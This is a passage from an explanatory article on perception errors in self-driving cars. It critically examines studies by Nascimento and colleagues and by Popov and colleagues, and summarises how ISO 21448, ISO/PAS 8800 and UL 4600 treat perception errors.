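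The study's other measure, the smallest distance between the car and another vehicle, has a problem. The average fell from 8.62 m in runs without error injection to 7.02 m in runs with it. In the runs set up for permanent errors, it fell by 1.73 m, although only about 18% of those runs actually contained an error. Even if the distance had been zero in all of that 18%, the average would have fallen by less than 1.6 m. The drop was also as large with a 1% probability of error as with 10%. Something else probably differed between the runs with and without injection, so comparisons among the runs with injection are more trustworthy than comparisons between the two groups. The collision figures seem less affected, since the runs with the fewest errors had about as many collisions as the runs without injection. Nascimento and colleagues recommend that future studies report how many errors actually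 occurred.

The controller was deliberately simple, and the team left the effect of smoothing detections over time to future work. A production car that does this might cope much better with intermittent errors.

### Is the recogniser or the planner the weaker part?

A planner can also cause an accident when perception is perfect. Popov and colleagues built a probabilistic model to compare accidents caused by the planner with those caused by perception errors. In the model, the car is in one of eight states, depending on whether it is at an intersection, whether it is driving faster than 15 m/s, and whether the situation requires braking. The team used recordings of human drivers to estimate how cars move between these states. Unlike the collision formula from Oboril and colleagues, the model represents how long hazards and errors last.

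The table shows two of the cases, over 9,100 hours of driving. The planner here includes any safety monitor that checks its decisions. An accident counts as serious if it happens at high speed.

| What can fail | Assumed failures | Serious accident | Minor accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception only | 1 in 1,000 hazards overlooked at first | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Planner only | 10⁻⁵ per hour | 1.2% | Just over 2% |

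Popov and colleagues describe the difference as two orders of magnitude, but these figures differ by factors of about 12 and 17. When both parts could fail, the result depended almost entirely on how often the planner failed after a timely detection. Popov and colleagues conclude that safety is very sensitive to the planner's reliability.

That conclusion depends heavily on the model's assumptions about misses. In the perception-only case, the car always detects the hazard after a delay averaging 0.8 to 2.9 seconds, depending on the situation, and it cannot crash during that delay. Even if the car met only ten braking situations an hour, it would overlook about 91 of them in 9,100 hours. An accident probability of 0.22% would then mean that only about one overlooked hazard in 40,000 ends in an accident. The risk is far higher for a car that misses a stopped vehicle for two seconds at motorway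 speed.

One failure figure is also a share of hazards and the other a rate per hour, so the table cannot show that planners are generally the weaker part. It does show that if a developer improves only the recogniser, the planner may soon cause most of the remaining accidents.

The model is more convincing about where perception errors do harm, because its assumptions are the same for each place. Overlooking the same share of hazards caused more serious accidents between intersections than at them when vehicles drove fast, and more minor accidents at intersections when they drove slowly. Popov and colleagues suggest that developers first improve perception for fast driving between intersections.

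### What the safety standards ask

Popov and colleagues write that safety standards give manufacturers guardrails but don't specify how to prove that a car is safe enough. Three of these standards deal directly with perception errors.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken. If a camera and its network both work as designed but miss a pedestrian in a dark coat, the cause is a "performance insufficiency" in the standard's terms. Developers have to look for such weaknesses and the conditions that trigger them, such as low sun or an unusual vehicle. They have to test the dangerous scenarios they know about, search for ones they don't, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Once the cars are on the road, they have to keep watching for new problems. The standard therefore covers both where errors occur, through the triggering conditions, and how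 often, through the criteria for acceptable risk.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies to machine learning and other AI in road vehicles. It builds on ISO 21448 and on ISO 26262, the older standard for faults in vehicle electronics. Developers derive requirements for the AI component from the safety requirements for the whole vehicle, so a limit on missed pedestrians should follow from a limit on collisions. They also need evidence that the training and test data suit the intended roads and conditions, and a plan for errors that remain after training.

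The safety standard UL 4600, whose third edition appeared in 2023, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe. It lists many topics that the argument must address, including missed objects, false detections and unfamiliar objects. Developers also choose safety performance indicators, which are measurements with limits that would reveal a false assumption in the argument. For example, if the argument assumes that the camera and radar rarely miss the same object, an indicator could count how often they do.

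| Standard | Main request about perception errors | Left to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Find the conditions that trigger errors and show that the remaining risk is acceptable | The acceptable risk, the amount of testing and how to search for unknown scenarios |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Derive limits for the AI component from vehicle safety and justify the data | The measures of error, their limits and the type of model |
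| UL 4600 | Argue, with evidence, that perception is good enough and monitor the assumptions | The structure of the argument, the indicators and their limits |

None of the three standards sets a maximum miss rate or a required number of test hours. This is reasonable, because the same miss rate can be safe in a slow delivery robot and dangerous in a car on a motorway. But two developers can then follow the same standard and accept very different risks. Developers also have to decide for themselves whether to limit how long a miss may last.

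Software updates also require judgement. UL 4600 requires developers to work out which parts of the safety case a change affects and to renew the evidence for those parts. This may be a small task for a new map of one street, but a retrained recogniser could require new evidence for every error rate in the argument.
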